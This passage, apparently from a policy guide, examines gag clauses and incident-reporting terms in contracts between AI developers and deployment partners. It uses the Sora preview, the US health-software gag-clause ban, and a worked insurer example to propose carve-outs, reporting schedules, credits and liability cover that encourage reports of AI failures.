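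OpenAI replied that Sora was still a research preview and that the artists' participation was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or use the tool. It said those who did had helped it choose features and safeguards. It also suspended access to Sora within hours.

The reply doesn't really answer the complaint about approval. An artist who doesn't have to give feedback may still be unable to show anyone a bad video. OpenAI had reasons for caution, since a realistic clip could mislead people and a preview's faults may not last. Those reasons would support labeling each clip, banning certain subjects, or delaying publication until release. A right to approve every output also lets the company publish the flattering clips and hold back the others, even if it never does so. Viewers then have the same problem as buyers who are given references chosen by the supplier.

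The suspension was a predictable response to artists sharing their access with strangers, so it can't be called a punishment for criticism. But it affected testers who had signed nothing. A tester who only wanted to criticise the programme could reasonably conclude that they could easily lose access.

### The American ban on gag clauses in health software

The United States has gone furthest against gag terms in health software. Hospitals use electronic health records to order drugs and tests, and a confusing screen can cause a doctor to enter the wrong dose. Vendors' contracts often stopped hospitals from showing such screens to anyone else. ONC, the federal office responsible for health software, restricted these terms from 30 June 2020 under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016.

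The rule, *Communications* (section 170.403 of the Code of Federal Regulations), prohibits a developer of certified health software from restricting what people say about six subjects: the software's usability, its security, users' experiences with it, how they have used it, how well it exchanges data with other systems, and the developer's business practices in exchanging health records. The rule covers speech in any form, including screenshots and video.

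Some speech has "unqualified protection" under the rule. A hospital can disclose anything about these subjects, including trade secrets, when the law requires it or when reporting a hazard to a government agency, an accreditation organisation or a patient safety organisation. The same protection covers reports to government about cybersecurity threats and unlawful practices, and reports that the developer has broken the certification rules. The hospital doesn't have to show that a problem harmed a patient.

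For other audiences, such as journalists or rival hospitals, the Code of Federal Regulations lets a developer keep five kinds of restriction:

- It can restrict its own employees and contractors. A hospital that builds its own software can't use this exception to silence staff who use it.
- It can protect aspects of the software that users don't see, such as source code.
- It can protect intellectual property, but only as far as necessary, and it can't forbid displays that count as fair use under copyright law.
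- It can require people not to alter screenshots except to resize or annotate them, and to share only as many as they need to make the point. Video is acceptable only for problems that a still image can't convey.
- It can keep information from joint product testing confidential until it releases the product.

The last exception sensibly addresses the problem in the Sora case. A developer can protect an unfinished product, but once it is on the market, testers may discuss the protected subjects under the same rules as everyone else.

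Developers generally can't stop a user from writing a blog post about a usability problem, according to ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification*. They also must not enforce old gag clauses. They must remove these clauses when they next renew or change a contract, and until then must notify customers every year that the clauses have no effect. The notices help because, as Newman and Sawicki point out, a void clause left in a contract will deter anyone who doesn't know it is void.

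The ban was still in force in August 2026. In October, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) removed or relaxed many other requirements for health software. Its list of revised conditions doesn't include the one on communications, so the ban appears to remain in force.

The rule covers only certified health software. A hospital that buys a separate AI tool to summarise consultations may get no protection if the tool isn't certified. Accuracy also isn't one of the six subjects. A doctor who complains about false sepsis alarms is probably describing a user's experience, but the exception for things users don't see could apply to a hospital that wants to publish how the model calculates its scores.

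### Whether hospitals published more after the ban

In *Electronic health record “gag clauses” and the prevalence of screenshots*, Bapna, Miller and Ratwani (2023) tested whether the ban had changed what researchers publish. They searched a medical database for American articles on the usability and safety of electronic health records, published between January 2015 and April 2023. Two of them read each article to see whether it showed a screenshot of a design fault. If it didn't, they judged whether a screenshot would have helped.

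| | 2015–2019 | 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant articles | 79 | 40 |
| Included a screenshot | 6 (7.6%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| Would have benefited from one | 8 (10.1%) | 8 (20%) |

The share of articles with screenshots stayed the same, and the share that lacked a useful screenshot roughly doubled. Bapna and colleagues conclude that the ban did not increase the use of screenshots.

That is a fair description of their sample, but the sample is small. With three articles out of 40, the true rate after the ban could be about 3% to 20%, so even a doubling is possible. The dates also make an effect harder to detect. The second group includes articles from the first half of 2020, before the ban began, and ONC did not start enforcing it until 5 April 2021. Research can take a year or more to appear in a journal, so some of the later authors had probably planned their articles under the old contracts.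 The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They add that authors in the earlier period may never have considered including a screenshot, which would make the need for one look smaller than it was.

Screenshots in journals are also only one sign of openness. A hospital could have used its new freedom to call another hospital, post on a forum or report a hazard to a patient safety organisation, none of which the study would have counted. The study therefore shows that no large, immediate increase in published examples followed the ban, but it isn't evidence that the ban failed to improve reporting in general.

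Bapna and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. Authors and publishers may not understand the rule, or hospitals may fear retaliation from a vendor they depend on for repairs and upgrades. The American Medical Association wants health system leaders, vendors and journal editors to explain the rule to the people it protects. That would reduce confusion, but it would do little for a hospital that already knows its rights and worries that the vendor will delay its next support request.

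The insurer's sums show how this second problem can outlast a gag term. Suppose it thinks that warning the ten other insurers would carry a 60% chance of losing its $400,000 in reference benefits. It also sees a 10% chance that the developer would win $500,000 for breach of confidence. The expected cost of the warning is:

0.60 × $400,000 + 0.10 × $500,000 = $240,000 + $50,000 = $290,000

A law that voids the gag term saves the insurer $50,000. The warning still has an expected cost of $240,000, and the benefit goes to ten other companies, so the insurer would stay quiet. Someone who studied the law would find that it had no effect.

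The ban is still worth having. Without it, even a hospital with a strong reason to speak could be sued for doing so, and a duty or reward for reporting would conflict with the contract. But a legislature or partner that removes a gag term should expect modest results until it also addresses the other reasons partners keep quiet. For journal articles, an editor's request would be one easy way to give authors a reason to speak. Bapna and colleagues propose that journals identify articles that need a screenshot and ask the authors for one.

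### Other legal limits on gag terms

Several laws outside health care also restrict gag terms, but each protects particular people or subjects.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can say, and to whom | Use to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Consumer Review Fairness Act | Individuals who accept standard terms they can't negotiate | Reviews and performance assessments, to anyone | None for the company; some for its policyholders |
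| US securities rule 21F-17 | Individuals | Possible breaches of securities law, to the SEC | Protects staff who think investors have been misled |
| California's SB 53 | Certain employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law, to authorities and some colleagues | None |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act, internally or to authorities, and publicly in some cases | Protects staff in the EU if the failure breaks the Act |

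The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that forbid reviews or penalise people for writing them. The Act also covers "performance assessments", a term that sounds broad enough to include tests of an AI model, so a person who subscribes to a chatbot has a good argument that a benchmark ban doesn't apply to them. Companies can still protect trade secrets. The Act's main weakness here is that it only protects individuals who had no real chance to negotiate. Most deployment partners are companies, and the Act doesn't help a company that signs a negotiated contract.

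Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede an individual from contacting the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It protects clients as well as employees. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over confidentiality agreements that it had asked some clients to sign when it gave them credits or settlements. The agreements let the clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it on their own initiative. A developer that offers a discount in return for silence could break the rule in the same way. The rule is irrelevant to most AI failures, such as a false exclusion in a claims letter, because they are not securities violations. It becomes relevant if a listed company tells investors that its assistant is reliable while knowing that it isn't.

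AI whistleblower laws mostly protect people who work for the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger. It protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing serious safety incidents, so it doesn't cover a claims handler who works for one of the developer's customers. US senators introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would cover independent contractors as well as employees, but not a customer's staff.

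The European rules are more useful to partners. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects workers who report breaches at their own organisation or at another one they deal with through their work, and no contract can waive that protection. A handler at an insurer in Dublin could therefore report the developer as well as the insurer. But the handler needs reasonable grounds to believe someone has broken the law, and many failures break no law. The directive also protects individuals, so it would not give the insurer itself a right to warn its competitors.

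None of these laws fully covers the insurer, which wants to tell other companies about an ordinary fault in a product they all use. It will need a contract that gives it the right to do so.

### A carve-out to ask for

A carve-out is a clause that exempts something from the rest of a contract. A partner could ask for one like this, which a lawyer should adapt to local law:

> Nothing in this agreement, in any policy it refers to, or in any later change to either stops the customer or its staff from (1) telling a public authority anything about how the system performs, without asking or informing the developer; (2) telling people who may have been affected by a failure what went wrong and how to put it right; (3) telling other users of the system about a failure and how to check for it; or (4) publishing true information about the system's performance, including test results and examples of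 its output. Fourteen days before publishing anything under (4), the customer will send the developer a copy. The developer may comment but may not forbid publication. Under (2) to (4), the customer will leave out personal data, the developer's source code and any feature the developer has not yet released. If a failure is a security weakness, the customer will also leave out the details an attacker would need until the developer has fixed it or 90 days have passed, whichever comes first.

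The opening words are needed because so many providers can change their terms without the partner's agreement. They also cover online policies, where a benchmark ban could otherwise reappear. Point 1 has no notice period because a partner that must warn the developer before contacting a regulator may never contact one. The wording covers the insurer's staff as well as the company, but the insurer's own employment contracts may also contain gag terms, which the developer can't remove.

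The insurer needs point 3 for its warning. It could describe the false exclusion about slow leaks and suggest that the others search their letters for the same sentence, without revealing a claim file or publishing anything. The developer may prefer this to an article in the trade press. In some countries, lawyers should check that competitors discuss only the fault, not prices or plans.

The 14 days in point 4 give the developer time to comment on mistakes without letting it block publication. An insurer could do real damage by blaming the model for an error in the insurer's own policy documents, and the developer is often best placed to notice. The developer could also ask the insurer to publish the developer's reply alongside the findings and to state which version of the model it tested, because results that were fair to an old version may be unfair to the new one.

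A developer can fairly insist on the exceptions at the end. Anthropic's revised terms for its Mythos partners likewise require them to leave time for a fix. The 90-day limit stops the developer from keeping a weakness secret indefinitely by never repairing it. The two sides might agree on a longer limit for a weakness that is unusually dangerous or slow to fix, but there should still be an end date. The privacy exception doesn't need one, because a claimant's medical details should stay private even after the developer has fixed the assistant.

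The exception for unreleased features follows the health-software rule and should expire when the feature goes on sale. Developers may also want to protect the hidden instructions that control the assistant, which is reasonable if the insurer can still publish the false sentence and the policy text it contradicts. A developer should not be able to classify an output as secret just because someone could use it to guess those instructions, since that argument would cover almost every output.

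Small customers on standard terms may be unable to negotiate any of this. A reference customer has more influence because the developer wants to use its name, and the best time to ask is before the customer agrees to that. If the developer rejects the whole clause, points 1 and 2 are the most important to keep. A customer has good reason to look for another supplier if the developer won't let it speak freely to a regulator or correct a letter that caused a policyholder to lose a valid claim.

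## Writing contracts that require and reward reports

The carve-out would let the insurer speak, but staying quiet is still cheaper, and nothing obliges the insurer to tell the developer about its 60 confirmed cases. A contract can require reports through notice clauses, which oblige one party to tell the other about a failure within a set time, and can reward them with payments or protections for the party that reports. Lawyers usually put such terms in a schedule, an annex to the main agreement.

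### What published models require

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) gives public bodies a template for buying AI for uses the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The clauses are not binding, and a second template covers other AI, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. Private companies may encounter the clauses too, since IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes them as a growing influence on private contracts.

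The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, has drafted two versions of a clause for AI contracts. The first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), appeared in March. The second, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026), followed in June and invited comments until 3 August before any decision to adopt it. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares the two. Data-protection contracts are an older model. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that processes personal data for a customer must tell that customer about a breach "without undue delay".

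| Model | What triggers notice to the buyer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses | The system does not meet the agreed requirements | Supplier must correct it "immediately" and inform the buyer; no hours or days |
| GSA, March draft | A confirmed or suspected security incident | 72 hours from discovery, then daily updates |
| GSA, June draft | A security incident, or any known breach of the clause | 72 hours |
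| GSA, both drafts | A change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes output less truthful | 7 days after the contractor identifies it |
| GSA, June draft | A planned material change | 30 days in advance |
| GSA, June draft | An emergency or unplanned change | Immediately |
| GDPR contracts | A breach of personal data | Without undue delay |

The insurer's false exclusions fit none of these triggers well. Under the EU clauses, the buyer has to write the required accuracy into an annex, which the template leaves blank. Sanchez-Graells argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses won't be ready to use until someone develops good options for the annexes. If the insurer leaves this one empty, its supplier can reply that a 0.5% error rate is appropriate.

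Under the GSA drafts, a false exclusion is not a security incident. If the assistant has made the error since launch, the contractor has no change to report either. The only remaining duty is the June draft's requirement to report any known breach of the clause within 72 hours. That draft also says the model "must be truthful", so read literally, it would require the contractor to report every false sentence it knew about. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) object that no current model can guarantee accuracy and that notices of every minor breach would help nobody. The Coalition represents contractors, who would have to file the notices. But the Coalition is right that the draft fails to define an AI incident separately from a security incident, so a contractor could read it as requiring either almost no reports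 of wrong answers or thousands of them.

All of these are also duties that the supplier owes to the buyer. Under the March draft, the government can test a model with its own benchmarks and "may" share the results with the contractor, but it doesn't have to. Vendors who have the test data could tune a product to pass, which is a reason to keep some tests secret. OMB's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), from the White House budget office, tells agencies to keep the data for independent tests away from vendors. The insurer can protect its tests in the same way by reporting failures from live letters but not sharing its next audit sample.

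A later memo from the same office, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires vendors to give users a way to send feedback, but only on outputs that breach the administration's principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A general inbox is enough. Agencies must set up ways for staff to report such outputs, but the memo doesn't require them to pass those reports to the vendor. A deployment partner that wants a duty to report in both directions will have to write its own clause for reports to the vendor.

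### What counts as reportable

The insurer could start with this definition:

> A failure is any output or action of the system that is wrong, unsafe or outside the agreed uses, whether or not anyone relied on it. Nobody has to know what caused a failure before reporting it. The customer will send (1) an urgent report of any failure that has injured someone, exposed personal data or caused someone to lose money or a benefit; (2) a pattern report of three or more similar failures within 30 days; and (3) a monthly summary of every other failure it has recorded.

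A narrow definition of an incident saves work but excludes near misses. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes a broad definition for telecoms regulators that includes degraded service, bias and unpredictable outcomes. It points out that the AI Act counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible", so a network whose service slowly gets worse might never qualify. A contract can reasonably define incidents at least as broadly as the paper does, because the reports go to the company that can fix the fault.

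A broad definition can overwhelm that company with reports. If the insurer sent a separate notice for each of its 60 letters, an engineer would read about the same false exclusion 60 times. The pattern rule combines them into one report with 60 examples. The threshold of three is arbitrary, and a hospital that uses a system for a few high-stakes decisions should report every failure individually. A manager who wants to avoid a report can still insist that three errors aren't "similar", so the risk manager, not the head of claims, should decide whether they are.

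Under the definition, handlers don't have to decide whether they have seen an incident or a near miss. GSA's March draft similarly includes a channel for operational concerns "without requiring incident classification".

### Who reports to whom

> The customer's risk manager sends reports to the developer's safety contact at the address in this schedule. A report that reaches any other employee of the developer counts as received, and that employee must forward it. If the system uses another company's model, the developer will pass the report to that company within three working days and remain responsible for answering the customer.

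Developers may resist the second sentence because it means training every account manager to recognise a report. Without that sentence, a customer can report by its deadline and still have its warning sit in the wrong inbox, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach did overnight.

The third sentence matters because the company that sells an assistant often hasn't built the model. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the four roles that GSA's June draft separates: developing the model, hosting it, configuring it for a particular use and delivering the finished product. One firm may fill several roles. The contractor must pass the relevant duties down to each firm or get its written assurance that it complies. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replies that large model providers don't negotiate their standard terms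 or write assurances for individual contracts.

If that is true, a small vendor can't honestly promise that the model's maker will fix a fault within a month, but it can promise to forward the report. The insurer should also get a list of the companies involved before it signs. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) notes that the June draft lets contractors wait up to 120 days after work begins before naming them, unless the contract sets another date. In those 120 days, the insurer's assistant would draft about 160,000 letters.

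### When the clock starts and how long it runs

> The customer will send a first notice within 24 hours of its risk manager learning of an urgent failure, or within five working days of the risk manager learning of a pattern. A first notice may be incomplete. The customer will send what it has learned since then within 15 days. Every notice will give the date an employee first saw the failure.

The reporting deadline could run from when a handler first sees the failure, when the risk manager hears of it, or when the company confirms it. Counting from the first sighting measures delay best, but it would put the insurer in breach whenever a handler kept quiet, and the insurer could then be penalized for reporting late. Counting from confirmation would give managers a reason to postpone confirming the failure. Counting from when the risk manager hears of it is a compromise, and the recorded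 date of the first sighting shows how much time passed before then.

The choice between a 24-hour and a 15-day reporting deadline depends on how much harm can occur before the report. At the invented insurer, 50 policyholders a month give up valid claims worth $2,000 each. In 15 days, 25 people would lose a total of $50,000. If the ten other insurers have the same fault at the same volume, their policyholders would lose another $500,000. Earlier notice would let the developer act or warn the other insurers sooner, but it would prevent these losses only if the developer did so.

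A 24-hour deadline also has drawbacks. The insurer needs someone on duty at weekends, many first notices will turn out to be wrong, and lawyers dislike signing a description of something nobody has investigated. With 15 days, the insurer could send the policy text, a count and a likely cause. The sample clause therefore requires a short notice first and a fuller one later, which the European Commission's standard data-processing clauses also allow. If either party has a legal deadline that depends on the other's notice, the contractual deadline has to be shorter than the legal one.

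Even the longer reporting deadline would be a large improvement on waiting for media coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 self-driving incidents from a database built on media reports and found a mean reporting delay of 170 days.

### What evidence to keep

> For each reported failure, each side will keep for two years whatever it holds of the following: the model version and settings, the instructions, the source documents, the input, the original output and any correction. The customer will remove personal data that the developer does not need. The developer may use this material only to reproduce, fix and test for the failure. Each month the customer will state how many outputs the system produced.

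GSA's drafts require contractors to keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident. That may be long enough to trace an intruder, but a policyholder might not question a refused claim until the following year. The EU model clauses require the supplier to keep the logs under its control for the length of the contract and then hand them to the buyer. That gives better protection, but it requires storing a lot of personal data about people whose letters were correct. A compromise is to keep records for two years only where someone has reported a failure. The insurer couldn't later investigate failures that nobody noticed at the time, so it should also keep a random sample of other drafts.

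Contract drafters have little settled practice to copy. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia for rules on halting AI systems. None fully specified what evidence people must preserve when they stop a system.

The sentence about permitted use addresses a problem in GSA's drafts, which forbid contractors to improve a system using feedback that includes government data and confidential information. Government data includes everything the model writes for the agency, so the drafts may forbid a contractor to learn from a bad answer that the agency reports. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warns that contractors could be unable to fix defects they discover. The government has good reason to worry that a vendor will train its next product on agency files, but a contract can prohibit training and still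 let an engineer use a bad answer to find and fix the fault.

The monthly output figure takes almost no effort to report and lets the developer turn failure counts into rates. Abraham and colleagues could calculate such rates for self-driving cars because California requires companies to report the miles their cars drive.

### What the developer must answer

> The developer will confirm receipt and name a contact within two working days. Within ten working days, or two for an urgent failure, it will confirm that it has reproduced the failure, request specific further information, or explain why it does not consider the output a failure. It will share any workaround as soon as it has one and report progress every 30 days until it closes the case. If it misses the ten-day deadline, the report counts as confirmed.

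The sample sets deadlines for answers but none for repairs. The EU model clauses are stricter and require the supplier to correct a nonconforming system immediately. After an audit, the buyer can also set a reasonable period for repairs, and a supplier that misses it is in default. These terms work well for a broken database connection, but a language model's developer may not know how to remove a fault without causing others. A fixed deadline gives the developer a reason to block the phrase "slow leaks" and leave the remaining false exclusions uncorrected.

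GSA's daily updates similarly suit a security incident, where the situation changes by the hour. If retraining a model takes two months, daily updates would produce sixty nearly identical emails.

Customers can exploit the last sentence of the clause by sending thirty reports on Christmas Eve and waiting for the deadline to pass. The parties could cap the number of reports that count as confirmed by default, but they shouldn't remove the rule, because without it the developer can avoid confirming anything by never replying.

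### Making notice run both ways

The insurer also needs to hear about failures that other customers have found. Sometimes only the developer can explain what happened. Perez recounts that the AI company Hugging Face stopped an intrusion in July 2026 without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

> If the developer confirms a failure that could affect the customer, or if two other customers report the same failure, the developer will warn the customer within five working days, or within 24 hours if the failure is urgent. The warning will describe the failure, list the affected versions and explain how to check for the failure, without naming whoever reported it. The developer will give the customer 30 days' notice of any planned change to the model, with access to both the old and new versions during that time.

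The GSA drafts come close to this, but a change in the service triggers their seven-day notice. Under that provision, a contractor that learns from one agency about a fault that was always there wouldn't have to warn the next agency. In the sample, the failure itself triggers the notice. Unconfirmed reports from two customers also count, because a developer could otherwise avoid bad publicity by being slow to confirm them.

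Too many warnings would be almost as bad as none. If fifty insurers each report two patterns a month, an unfiltered service would send each insurer up to 98 warnings a month. The developer should therefore send each customer only the warnings that match its product and task. The developer also can't fully hide who made a report. If only one customer writes letters about flood damage, its competitors will guess that a warning about those letters came from that customer.

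The last sentence of the clause follows GSA's March draft, which asks contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer a new model alongside the old one for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. The insurer could use that time to run a few hundred old claims through both versions and count the false exclusions. If the new version is worse, the insurer can object before any policyholder receives a letter from it.

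### Telling people outside the contract

The customer's duty to tell the developer about a failure must not require it to tell the developer before anyone else. The schedule should say that nothing in it delays disclosures the carve-out allows the customer to make to regulators, affected people, other customers or the public. Otherwise, the developer could argue that a failure remains confidential until it finishes investigating, and a slow investigation would keep everyone else uninformed.

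The public models protect less than the carve-out does. Under OMB's April memo, contracts must not stop agencies from disclosing test results *internally*, but that doesn't help an agency that wants to warn a city government. The European Commission's clauses go further by letting the buyer publish the conclusions of its audits. However, the buyer may audit the supplier only once a year or after a substantial modification, so audit reports are a poor way to warn people about a letter they received last week.

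### Discounts and testimonials that survive criticism

So far the schedule lists what the insurer has to report. It will work better if reporting doesn't also cost the insurer money, and the largest cost the insurer calculated earlier was the risk to its reference benefits.

> The discount is 20% for three years. It does not depend on what the customer says about the system, how many failures it reports or whether it agrees to speak to a prospective buyer. If the customer does take a reference call, the developer will pay the same fee whatever the customer says.

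The separate fee keeps a customer from taking the discount and then refusing all reference work. It also makes it harder for the developer to disguise a reward for praise. Nobody appears to have tested whether customers with fixed discounts report more failures. The closest example is probably MetroHealth, which stayed in the top tier of Epic's honor roll after it took part in a study that found many false alarms. One case is weak evidence, but customers can learn that criticism is safe only from cases like this. A developer that already grades its customers, as Epic does, could also award points for confirmed reports.

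A developer can get around the clause by raising a critic's price at renewal or answering its support calls last. To limit this, the contract can set the renewal price by formula and promise the same response times to every customer on the same plan. The developer's staff may still be unfriendly, so some risk will remain.

Testimonials need a term of their own:

> The customer may change or withdraw its testimonial at any time without giving a reason, and the developer will update its website and sales material within five working days. Each testimonial will show its date and any discount or other benefit the customer receives, and will expire after 12 months unless the customer renews it.

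The testimonials have an expiry date because withdrawing one attracts attention. If the insurer's logo suddenly disappears, buyers and journalists may ask why, so the head of claims may prefer to leave the old quotation up. When every testimonial expires after a year, people can't conclude much from a lapse.

American advertising rules already require some of this. Under the Endorsement Guides of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, an advertiser must clearly disclose any connection with an endorser that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement, unless the audience would expect the connection. The disclosure must explain the nature of the connection but not every detail. If an advertisement presents someone as a user of a product, the advertiser may run the advertisement only while it has good reason to believe that person still uses the product.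 If the endorser is an expert, the advertiser also needs good reason to believe the expert still holds the same view.

An insurer that still uses the assistant but no longer recommends it could therefore stay on the developer's website without an obvious breach, unless the head of claims counts as an expert. The Guides are also written mainly for consumer advertising, so it is less certain how they apply to a sale between two large companies. A contract can settle both questions.

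Disclosure alone has a mixed record. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the estimators didn't discount their advice enough. A developer can also comply with a vague phrase such as "the customer takes part in our partner programme", which is less useful than "the customer receives a 20% discount".

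### Credits and bounties for confirmed reports

Cloud contracts commonly give customers service credits, which reduce the next bill when the service has been unavailable for too long. These credits compensate for a failure whether or not the customer tells anyone something new. An AI contract could instead pay for the information:

> The developer will credit the customer $20,000 for each distinct fault that the customer reports first and the developer confirms, up to $60,000 a year. Other customers who send useful evidence about the same fault will receive $2,000. The developer may not make a credit conditional on secrecy.

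A fault is the underlying problem, so 60 letters with the same false exclusion earn one credit. If the developer paid per letter, the insurer would gain from letting the error continue. The smaller payment encourages later reports, which show how widespread the fault is. Customers may still try to split one fault into several, or use strange instructions to provoke errors that would never occur in their work. Limiting credits to failures in normal use mostly prevents customers from profiting from provoked errors.

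Developers can cheat as well, by refusing to confirm genuine faults or by deciding that someone else reported them first. An independent engineer, paid jointly by both sides, could settle disputes. OMB's April memo advises agencies that use contract incentives to consider carefully whether their metrics match the outcomes they want, which is sensible advice for any such scheme.

Flaw bounties are similar payments that are usually open to outsiders. The best evidence for them comes from security. Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner found in 2013 that about a quarter of the vulnerabilities Google and Mozilla had patched in their browsers over roughly three years came from their bounty programmes. Each programme had cost less than $600,000, which compared well with hiring full-time researchers. But the people who earned these bounties went looking for flaws, and a browser vulnerability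 is usually easier to verify than a misleading sentence. Claims handlers come across failures while doing other work, so a bounty is unlikely to affect them as strongly.

If a developer opens its bounty programme to customers, it should pay the customer company rather than the individual employee. A handler who could claim $5,000 personally might keep a false exclusion secret from the risk manager until the payment arrived. The insurer could use the money to fund the time handlers need to write reports. Both sides should also read the programme's secrecy rules, since a bounty that forbids the recipient ever to discuss the flaw has the same effect as a gag term.

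### Liability cover and insurance conditions

A customer may worry less about losing a discount than about writing down something that a court could use against it. A contract can make the written report an advantage:

> If the customer reports a failure on time, the developer will cover half of the customer's resulting losses, up to $500,000. If the report is late, the developer may reduce this payment only by the amount the delay added to the loss. A report is not an admission of fault, and neither side will use the fact that the other sent one as evidence against it.

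The second sentence prevents the developer from refusing to pay because the report came a day late. Without it, a customer that has missed the deadline would gain nothing by reporting. The last sentence binds the two companies but not a policyholder who sues, and a court may order the insurer to hand over the report.

According to Crowell & Moring, GSA's March draft made a contractor liable for the cost of removing its system if the government terminated the contract for breach of the neutrality and truthfulness principles, with no chance to fix the problem first. The June draft caps that liability and applies it only if the contractor fails to correct the problem after written notice. A contractor that can fix a fault before becoming liable has less reason to hide it. But the June draft doesn't specify how long the contractor would have or what percentage the cap would be, so bidders can't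 yet tell how much protection they would get.

The insurer could abuse this cover by sending a vague notice about everything that could go wrong, just to secure payment later, so a valid notice should include at least one example. The insurer might also check its letters less carefully because the developer would share the loss. Covering only half the loss gives the insurer a reason to keep checking, since it bears the rest.

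Insurance companies buy liability insurance too, and the hypothetical insurer's own policy may have notice conditions. Professional liability policies often cover only claims both made and reported during the policy year. Many also let the policyholder report circumstances that might lead to a claim, so that any claim arising from them later counts towards the current year. This is a strong reason to report early, because the next year's policy may exclude a problem the policyholder already knew about.

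Other terms of the same policy may discourage candour. Many policies forbid the policyholder to admit liability without the underwriter's consent, and a cautious lawyer may read that as a reason to tell the developer nothing. The insurer should ask its underwriter to agree in advance that reports under the schedule are not admissions. It should also ask how reports affect the premium. If the premium rises with every notice, reporting will again cost the insurer money, which the fixed discount was meant to prevent.

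### The insurer's calculation under the new contract

In the earlier model, the insurer stayed quiet because it expected a report to save it $100,000 but cost it $135,000. The saving would come from cutting the chance of a $1 million loss from 15% without a report (*p*) to 5% with one (*q*). The cost was a 30% chance (λ) of losing $400,000 in benefits, plus $15,000 to prepare the report.

Suppose the fixed discount reduces λ from 30% to 5%. The remaining 5% allows for a developer that finds some other way to punish a critic. The cost of reporting becomes:

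0.05 × $400,000 + $15,000 = $35,000

The gain is still $100,000, so the insurer is now $65,000 better off if it reports. No other term has to change.

The result is sensitive to the chance of exposure. If reporting still leaves a 5% chance, the insurer breaks even when *p* is 8.5%. Below that, it is better off keeping quiet, even though reporting would put its discount at little risk.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | Gain from reporting | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
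|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 15% | 5% | $100,000 | $35,000 | Report |
| The insurer adds a second check to its letters | 7% | 5% | $20,000 | $35,000 | Stay quiet |
| A fault that outsiders can hardly notice | 3% | 2% | $10,000 | $35,000 | Stay quiet |
| Original estimates, but $2 million in benefits | 15% | 5% | $100,000 | $115,000 | Stay quiet |

The situation in the second row is common because adding a check is sensible. The last row shows that even a 5% risk is too high if the benefits are large enough.

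Liability cover changes the second row. If a timely report means that the developer pays half of a $1 million loss, exposure after a report costs the insurer $500,000. The two choices then cost:

Staying quiet: 0.07 × $1,000,000 = $70,000

Reporting: 0.05 × $500,000 + $20,000 + $15,000 = $60,000

Reporting is now $10,000 cheaper. Cover alone isn't enough for the fault that outsiders can hardly notice, because silence costs $30,000 and reporting costs $45,000. A $20,000 credit would lower the cost of reporting to $25,000, but only if the insurer is sure of getting it. If the insurer expects the developer to confirm only 70% of genuine faults, the credit is worth $14,000, reporting costs $31,000, and the insurer stays quiet. The deadline for the developer's answer therefore affects whether the insurer reports.

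The developer can probably afford these payments. In that last case, the credit and the expected cost of the cover total at most $30,000. If the ten other insurers face the same risks, a fix saves each of them $10,000, or $100,000 in total. The developer could recover its costs by charging each of them $3,000 more.

With a fault that is almost impossible to detect from outside, however, *p* may be close to zero, and no plausible credit competes with the $1.2 million a year in valid claims that the insurer doesn't pay. For such faults, the contract should remove the decision:

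> Every three months, the customer will check a random sample of at least 1,250 drafts that mention an exclusion. Its risk manager will send the developer the results within ten working days, even if the customer has found no failures.

The insurer can still audit carelessly, so the developer should be able to have an independent reviewer recheck 100 of the drafts. But the risk manager no longer needs the head of claims to agree that a failure is worth mentioning, and if the insurer sends nothing, the developer will know by the eleventh working day.

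## Handling partner reports at the developer

Suppose the insurer signs the new contract, and its risk manager sends the developer one pattern report with all 60 confirmed letters. The contract sets deadlines for the developer's answer, but an engineer still has to find out why the assistant invents exclusions, and the cause may embarrass either company.

### Receiving and reproducing a report

When the developer confirms receipt, it should ask whether the customer has told anyone else about the failure or plans to. People who handle reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to set priorities. Only two of the twelve reporting systems in the comparison collected it: Google's and the one run by CERT, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

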